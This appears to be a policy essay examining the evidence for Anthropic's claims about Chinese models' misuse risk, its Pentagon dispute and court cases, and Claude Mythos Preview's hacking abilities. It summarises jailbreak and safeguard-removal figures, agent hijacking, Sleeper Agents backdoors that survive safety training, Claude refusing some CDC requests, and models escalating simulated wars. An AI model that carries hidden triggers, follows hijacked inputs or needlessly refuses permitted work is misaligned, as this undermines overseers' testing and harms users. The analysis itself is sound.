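A model can be less able than its rivals and still be dangerous, because the danger depends on what it can do at all. The risk from each dangerous request is roughly the chance that the model answers it, multiplied by how much a typical answer adds to what an attacker could do without AI. On Anthropic's 24 questions, R1-0528 answered 83% and the more compliant Claude model 50%, so Claude's answers would have to add about 1.7 times as much for the risk to be equal. CAISI's jailbreak figures were 94% for DeepSeek and 8% for the US models, whose answers would have to add nearly 12 times as much.

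But if *u* is close to zero, so is the risk, however readily the model complies. Amodei accepted this in the same interview, when he said that a model that is "not that powerful" is "not concerning either way", whether open or closed. On Anthropic's own evidence, DeepSeek's biology results in 2025 were in that range. They were a warning about the next models, because a developer that releases weak models without safeguards may do the same with strong ones. A researcher who had led OpenAI's work on dangerous capabilities made this point in Lawfare, asking what would happen if a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" became widely available.

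In cybersecurity, *u* is no longer close to zero. On a test where GLM-5.2 and an earlier Claude model had both scored zero, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and Vonk estimates that removing its safeguards costs about $1,200, after which *r* is close to 100%. A model slightly weaker than Mythos Preview can therefore pose far more misuse risk. Fasano and colleagues point out that defenders can use it too. Some evidence also comes from real attacks, though again without a comparison group. After hackers broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee described an attack tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

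The value of *r* is so high because the weights are public, as they would be for an open model from California. A rule aimed at this risk would have to cover American open models too.

### Who gains, and who checked

Anthropic sells models that compete with DeepSeek's, and chip controls would hold DeepSeek back. Chinese commentators quickly noticed this. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* quotes one who accepted that safety matters but warned against using it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another accused Amodei of double standards.

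The objection is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it does not show that the findings are false. Anthropic also reported findings that did not help its case, including Claude's middling refusal rate and the absence of materially new risks. CAISI does not sell models, but it belongs to a department whose head used its report to announce that "American AI dominates". CAISI's later findings on V4 Pro's price and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking fit that message poorly, which makes them more believable. Some people who cite CAISI are less careful. An August 2026 article in Just Security, which calls for direct action to "degrade China's AI developers", describes Chinese safeguards as "consistently weak", a month after CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed.

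Outsiders have confirmed the gap in ability better than the other claims. CAISI and UK AISI both found that Chinese models were behind, though by different margins in different fields. CAISI published on GLM-5.3's hacking ability before Anthropic did, and Z.ai had reported high scores and restricted early access to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Commercial rivalry is a poor explanation for Anthropic's finding when the model's maker and a government laboratory also agree that the model is good at hacking.

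The evidence on safeguards is less settled. CAISI's 94% figure supports Anthropic's general claim that DeepSeek's models were easy to misuse, but CAISI used different requests and a jailbreak. The comparison with US models also depends on the set-up. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its public service, and ran the US models with their filters on. This realistically shows what an attacker can get, but it may understate the safeguards on Z.ai's public service. No one has done a comparable check of the claim that DeepSeek's model was the worst Anthropic had ever tested for bioweapons information, because Anthropic never published the questions. Anthropic could let CAISI repeat the test in private, and Clark asked Congress to fund this kind of confidential government testing.

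## The Pentagon dispute: too unreliable for autonomous weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its own models should not be used in fully autonomous weapons because they were too unreliable. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides have been in court since.

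Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and select and attack targets by themselves. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and said fully autonomous ones might also prove critical one day. He therefore objected to today's systems rather than to such weapons in principle. He added that fully autonomous weapons would need guardrails that do not yet exist, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on reliability.

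Amodei objected to surveillance because, he argued, AI is now powerful enough to assemble scattered data into a picture of anyone's life. The US government can already buy such data, including records of Americans' movements and web browsing, without a warrant. A better model would strengthen his case against surveillance but weaken his case against autonomous weapons, so tests of reliability matter mainly to the weapons case.

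### What evidence Anthropic offered

Most public information about the private negotiations comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Amodei told the Pentagon by email that Anthropic's view of Claude came from training and testing it. In January he said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Neither Lin's account of the emails nor Amodei's public statement includes error rates.

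No published evaluation appears to measure how reliable a language model would be in an autonomous weapon. Testers would have to specify the sensors, the terrain and an enemy trying to deceive the system, then count how often it attacked the wrong target and compare that with trained soldiers who had the same information. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can ever do something harmful, whereas a weapon has to work nearly every time. Some public research does put language models in military roles. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, tested five models running countries in simulated wargames and found that all five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. But this is evidence about strategy, and a model that is poor at strategy could still identify targets accurately.

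Amodei's claim is still plausible. CAISI had shown that attackers can hijack AI agents through what the agents read, and an enemy controls much of what a weapon's sensors detect. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic in a meeting that its concerns were "understandable", according to an account that the government did not dispute. The burden of proof also favours Amodei, because anyone who wants to let a machine decide whom to kill should have to show that it is reliable.

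The lack of figures matters more for the future. Amodei's limit is supposed to last until the technology improves, but he did not say how reliable a system would have to be or who would test it. Outsiders would therefore have no standard to cite if Anthropic kept the limit long after it stopped making sense, or dropped it under commercial pressure. Anthropic could have published at least some examples of Claude's failures, while withholding any that might show an enemy how to fool a weapon.

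### The government's position

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always barred the two disputed uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked instead for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording.

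The government argues that Congress, the courts and the chain of command decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its contractors. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the immediate practical stakes were small, and the two sides were fighting over who gets to set the limit.

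The Pentagon worried partly that a commander in a crisis would have to wait for Anthropic's approval. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but if Michael's account is right, the policy itself could have given the company such a role.

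On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. At 3:47 pm on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. In its earlier order of March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

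Michael gave the technical justification in a four-page memorandum three days after the announcement. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

The claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation did not hold up. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or reach a deployed model, and that a deployed model does not change. The government did not rebut this evidence. On 17 March Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates.

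That second risk, that Anthropic might hide something in a future version, is harder to dismiss. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, and that the government had produced no evidence that its tests would miss a hidden change. The government could have cited Anthropic's own research. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. They found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour, which a test would miss if it never included the trigger.

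But this is true of every supplier's models. The government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic. Its best example of a safeguard obstructing government work was from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Those refusals were visible and Anthropic helped to fix the problem, whereas the government, as Lawfare describes its case, feared guardrails that Anthropic had not disclosed.

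Anthropic cited the unpredictability of AI as a reason not to put Claude in charge of weapons, and the Pentagon cited it as a reason not to trust Anthropic. The Pentagon's argument also weakens its own demand, because if its testers cannot be sure what is inside a model, they should hesitate to let the model choose targets, whoever made it. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since repeated tests can measure how often a model makes ordinary mistakes without revealing a sabotaged response to a rare trigger. Anthropic had a similar difficulty, because it told the court that the Pentagon's testing was thorough, and testing that thorough might also show when Claude is ready for use in a weapon.

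### A security risk and essential to security

One of Hegseth's threats implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the other implied that Claude was essential to it. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", but both descriptions can be true. An untrusted supplier is most dangerous when its customer cannot do without the product. If a country bought all its missile guidance chips from a factory it suspected of sabotage, the security risk would be serious because the chips were essential.

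The two remedies conflict. The designation would remove Anthropic from military systems, while the Defense Production Act would force it to keep supplying them, without its restrictions. If the government seriously expected sabotage from Anthropic, it would be unwise to compel the company to build the government's next model. Because Hegseth offered the two as alternatives, they look more like pressure in a negotiation than conclusions from a risk assessment.

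Officials' later actions are better evidence against them. The military's reliance on Claude can explain why they allowed six months to remove it. An email from Michael is harder to explain. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." A contract could not have removed the danger the government described, because it told the court that it feared secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Officials also kept discussing how agencies might use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, though some agencies may have valued Mythos more than they feared its maker. Lin nevertheless concluded that none of this was consistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

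### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. Lin considered section 3252, a procurement law that originated in 2010. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Measure | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| President's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products | No specific statute | Lin ruled against the agencies that had carried it out, 27 August |
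| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Lin found it unlawful, 27 August |
| Supply-chain designation | Section 3252 | Lin found it unlawful, 27 August |
| Exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | 2018 Act | D.C. Circuit upheld it 2–1, 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She also found that the Pentagon had not explained why less intrusive measures would not work, though the law required it to consider them. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to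 buy its AI from someone else. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial interference during "an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that distrust of the vendor and AI's unpredictability could justify the label (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government dissatisfied with a model can choose not to buy it. In June the Pentagon reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's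 supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026).

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national-security risk covered by the 2018 Act, and that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. That definition is broader than the one Lin applied because it covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary.

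Both rulings can stand because they rest on different statutes. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) summarises a filing in which the government made this point about the California decision. But the courts treated similar facts very differently. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its product and found none, while the majority in Washington gave the Secretary far more room to judge a technology that nobody fully understands. This deference could discourage candour, because a developer that openly describes how unpredictable its models are may give the government a reason to exclude them.

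On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning, although Congress had explained which threats the law was meant to address. The court had not announced a decision on the request by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

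### A rule for every vendor

On 5 June, while the courts were considering one company's case, the president signed a memorandum that applies to all AI companies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this and the memorandum's other policies, though they can grant waivers for up to a year.

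This rule is a better answer to Michael's worry than the designation was. Any supplier could make a hidden change, so a rule that covers every supplier fits the risk, and nobody has to decide that an American company is an enemy. It also resembles the less intrusive measures that the Pentagon should have considered in March. Its effect on usage limits is less clear. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company has the capability "to prevent use of" such a system. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in its contracts, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. A lawyer could argue either way about whether a promise not to use a model for something gives its maker that capability.

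NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, which it defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Like Amodei, the White House gave no figure for how reliable the AI must be. It gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods, and gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The existing directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the Pentagon much discretion. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update might radically change the American approach to AI in warfare.

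The memorandum forbids surveillance only if it is "unauthorized or unlawful". That does not answer Amodei's complaint, which was about surveillance that is legal because the law is out of date. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

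### Is Anthropic's limit too narrow?

Some critics, including Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, think Anthropic's own argument about reliability should rule out more military uses than the company excludes. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued that attention to hypothetical chemical and biological weapons had obscured militaries' existing use of AI for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. They concluded that military systems might need to be insulated from commercial models altogether.

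According to Amodei, the Pentagon used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. A mistake in an intelligence summary can kill people if someone acts on it, just as a mistake in a weapon can. Anthropic's limit on weapons depends on whether a person makes the final decision, and people usually defend that distinction by arguing that the person will catch the machine's errors.

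To check a machine's output, a reviewer needs enough time, some information that did not come from the machine, and the freedom to say no. The best-known dispute over AI-generated target lists is about whether reviewers had any of these. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to check that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

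If the officers were right, human review caught very few errors. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked, and a reviewer who checks only that a target is male cannot tell whether he is the wrong man. The review was a real safeguard if the military was right. Both accounts include a human reviewer, so the presence of one does not show whether the review worked.

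The Lavender case shows that the claim about human review needs its own evidence. It doesn't show that AI makes targeting worse, since analysts without it also make mistakes and might make more. Lavender also wasn't a language model, so its error rate can't be used to estimate Claude's. Testing human review would be fairly simple. Testers could plant known errors in a list of simulated targets, give reviewers the time they would have in a real operation, and count how many errors they caught. A second group could build its own list from the same intelligence without AI. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has published such a trial, so there is as little public evidence for Anthropic's decision to let Claude help plan operations as for its refusal to let Claude control weapons.

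## Claude Mythos Preview and the executive order of June 2026

On 7 April 2026, five weeks after the Pentagon formally designated it a supply-chain risk, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wrote that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. It expected these abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

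Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through Project Glasswing. The project began with 11 partners (including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted defenders to fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. It hoped to release models of this class widely once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. In October it expanded a separate programme that gives vetted security professionals access to its most capable models, and moved the Glasswing members into it.

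Anthropic also concluded that the United States and its allies had another reason to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. It offered to help governments assess such models but proposed no particular law.

### What Anthropic could show

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. The clearest gain was in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. This ability was one of the main reasons for the restricted release, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. One security researcher objected that the Firefox attack required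 common security features to be off, according to Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*

Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. This anecdote is the closest thing in the announcement to evidence of uplift for novices, but it has no count of failures and no comparison group.

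Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Partly to address this, they published cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the withheld documents, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Once a document is released, anyone can use its hash to confirm that Anthropic had it in April, and can read it to judge whether the flaw is serious. Anthropic had published nothing comparable with its 2023 warning about bioweapons.

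The figure of "thousands" of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic assumed the remaining reports would be about as accurate. But it sends the most severe ones for review first, so the 198 may not have been typical.

### AISI's results

The AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview and ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete any of these challenges before April 2025.

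The AI Security Institute (AISI) then used two cyber ranges, which *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes. One simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that this attack would take a person about 20 hours. The other simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

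| Model | Corporate network | Industrial system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished; 16 of 32 steps on average | Never finished |
| Mythos Preview, first version | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Never finished |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Never finished |

The first version's failure on the industrial range is hard to interpret because the model got stuck in the network's office computers, so the test didn't show what it could do to industrial equipment. The newer version got past that point a month later.

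Ten attempts are also very few. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between three successes and six about 37% of the time. The industrial range is better evidence of progress, because no model had finished it before.

AISI made the attacker's job easier in three ways. It gave the model access to the network from the start, the network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The missing penalty matters because an attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can retry freely has a 51% chance of at least one success in two attempts and 83% in five, if the attempts are independent. An attacker whose first failure alerts the security team may get no second attempt.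 On the other hand, AISI capped how much computing the model could use per attempt, and the model's performance was still improving at the cap.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network. It could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Some readers overstated the model's limits. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", although AISI had not tested it on such networks.

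### How small networks became critical infrastructure

Most of the public discussion was about much larger targets. According to *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, Anthropic and its partners warned that attackers could use the model to bring down banks, hospitals or national infrastructure within hours. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, whom Newport quotes, wrote that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation could hack "any major infrastructure system". By June the lawyer Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, was tracing the new executive order to a fear that Mythos could expose critical infrastructure to attack.

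These writers were drawing on Anthropic's announcement, not AISI's findings. In it, Anthropic described Glasswing as an effort to secure "the world's most critical software" and said that the software used for banking, medical records and power grids has always contained bugs. This is a reasonable cause for concern, since a hospital that runs a flawed operating system has the flaw too. But to shut the hospital down, an attacker must also reach the right machine, get past the other defences and know what to do once inside. AISI's ranges, the main public test of whether Mythos Preview could link such stages, did not include the defences.

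The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because some critical infrastructure is small and weakly defended. The executive order that followed in June lists "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" as examples of critical infrastructure operators that need help. AISI's findings were directly relevant to organisations like these, at least where an attacker already had access. The findings did not support Friedman's use of "any", or the idea that a major bank would be compromised as easily as AISI's simulated company.

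### Washington's response

The first official response came on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to a meeting at short notice and told them to prepare for Mythos and similar models. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders the same week. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", though Anthropic's announcement had presented the decision as the company's own.

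By early May the White House was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* notes that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none.

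The next day Hassett went much further, telling Fox Business that the administration was considering an order under which future models would be released only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", and that "Mythos is the first" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it works and is safe. No one could have met that standard for a frontier model in 2026, because tests cannot rule out dangerous abilities.

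Within hours, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, posted that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) described this as a sign that FDA-style approval was unlikely.

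The order officials drafted was far milder. A developer could choose to let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before giving it to trusted partners, and the draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Even so, President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March, had each spoken to Trump since the previous evening. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says Sacks feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Trump said the order might have got in the way of America's lead over China. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other people on Trump's own side had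 urged him to make testing mandatory.

Trump signed a revised version of the executive order on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found it nearly identical to the draft, except that it shortened a 90-day period to 30 days.

### What the order does

Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or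 permit for a new model.

The 30 days therefore come before trusted partners get the model, which happens before public release. Some of Anthropic's partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April, so under this arrangement officials would have needed access in about February or early March.

Thirty days should be long enough for testing, since SecureBio later needed only 18 days to examine GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is far too short for repairs. Anthropic's own disclosure schedule allows 135 days per flaw, and developers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws by the day of the announcement. The government can use a 30-day review to learn what is coming and warn the most exposed organisations, but most of the flaws a model finds will remain unpatched when the review ends.

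The rest of the order is mainly about defence. It tells agencies to secure their systems, creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and patching flaws, and asks officials to help small operators get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* questioned the choice of the Treasury, because much of the government's technical expertise is in departments that are only consulted.

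Critics attacked the voluntary review from both sides. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called its voluntary nature a "continuing fiction". Thierer had a point, because a company that sells to the government or depends on its goodwill may find it hard to refuse an invitation from the NSA. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict two newer Anthropic models, which showed that officials did not need this order to stop a release.

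The secrecy is a more serious problem for anyone judging the rule by its evidence. Publishing a detailed cyber benchmark could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But if both the test and the threshold are classified, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA designated a model because of its score or for some other reason. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, conceded that such a benchmark gives officials a way to favour some companies over others. The AI auditor Rumman Chowdhury told Goldman that she feared evaluations would become "another political tool". The government could reduce this risk by publishing the kinds of ability it tests and the number of models it has designated, which would help attackers very little.

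### What Mythos changed

Much of this would probably have happened without Mythos. According to MeriTalk, CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and the new agreements extended that work to more companies. One of Axios's sources said the Pentagon testing plan was also in progress before Anthropic's announcement. President Biden's 2023 order had already required developers to report their safety tests.

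The clearest effects of Mythos were the bank meeting, which was explicitly about the model, and the urgency with which a White House opposed to AI regulation took up testing. Hassett named the model as the reason for the order. The Treasury's leading role and the idea of giving trusted partners early access also seem to come from that spring, since Glasswing worked in much the same way. The order names no model and cites no test results, so the evidence for the connection is its timing and what officials said.

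If Mythos did cause these things, it did so mostly through Anthropic's own account of it. Bessent and Powell met the banks before AISI had published anything about the model. CAISI or the intelligence agencies may have given officials results in private, but the public record shows that the government reacted first to Anthropic's announcement and briefings. Those were enough to justify a warning to banks, but hardly enough to justify a compulsory approval regime.

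### Was it marketing?

Many people suspected that the warning was an advertisement. Sacks said it was hard to ignore Anthropic's "history of scare tactics", and the security specialist Alex Stamos mocked its "marketing schtick", The Star reports. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"* that the alarm was mostly hype and that many smaller models were just as capable. But Sacks also said that the world had "no choice" but to take the threat seriously, and Stamos thought that AI hackers were a real danger.

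Anthropic had something to gain. There were rumours of a stock market listing, and a model too dangerous to sell is memorable advertising for the models that are on sale. But withholding it also lost Anthropic revenue, at least for a while. Martin observed that organisations rarely lose money "by predicting calamity", which applies to security companies as well as AI developers. These incentives do not show whether the claims were true.

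The best-known evidence against them came from AISLE, a start-up with its own system for finding flaws. AISLE reported that small, cheap open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and that all eight models it tried spotted one of them. However, AISLE had given the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints, as a reader pointed out under Newport's essay by quoting AISLE's own report. The test therefore left out most of the difficulty, which lies in searching a large program without knowing where to look or whether there is anything to find.

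Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June. On a combined index of about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch explained that some people had thought the two models were equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or used benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum.

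Epoch was much less certain that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was funding up to $100 million of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

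The security company XBOW also got mixed results when it tested Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, but that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. XBOW rated Mythos Preview only "mediocre" at judging whether commands were safe to run.

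Anthropic's claim about exploits has held up well, with support from AISI and Epoch. Its claim to have found a large number of flaws is probably also true, though the money spent on the search may have contributed as much as the model did. The accusation of marketing is fairest for the more dramatic forecasts about infrastructure, which went well beyond anything Anthropic or AISI had measured.

### What happened next

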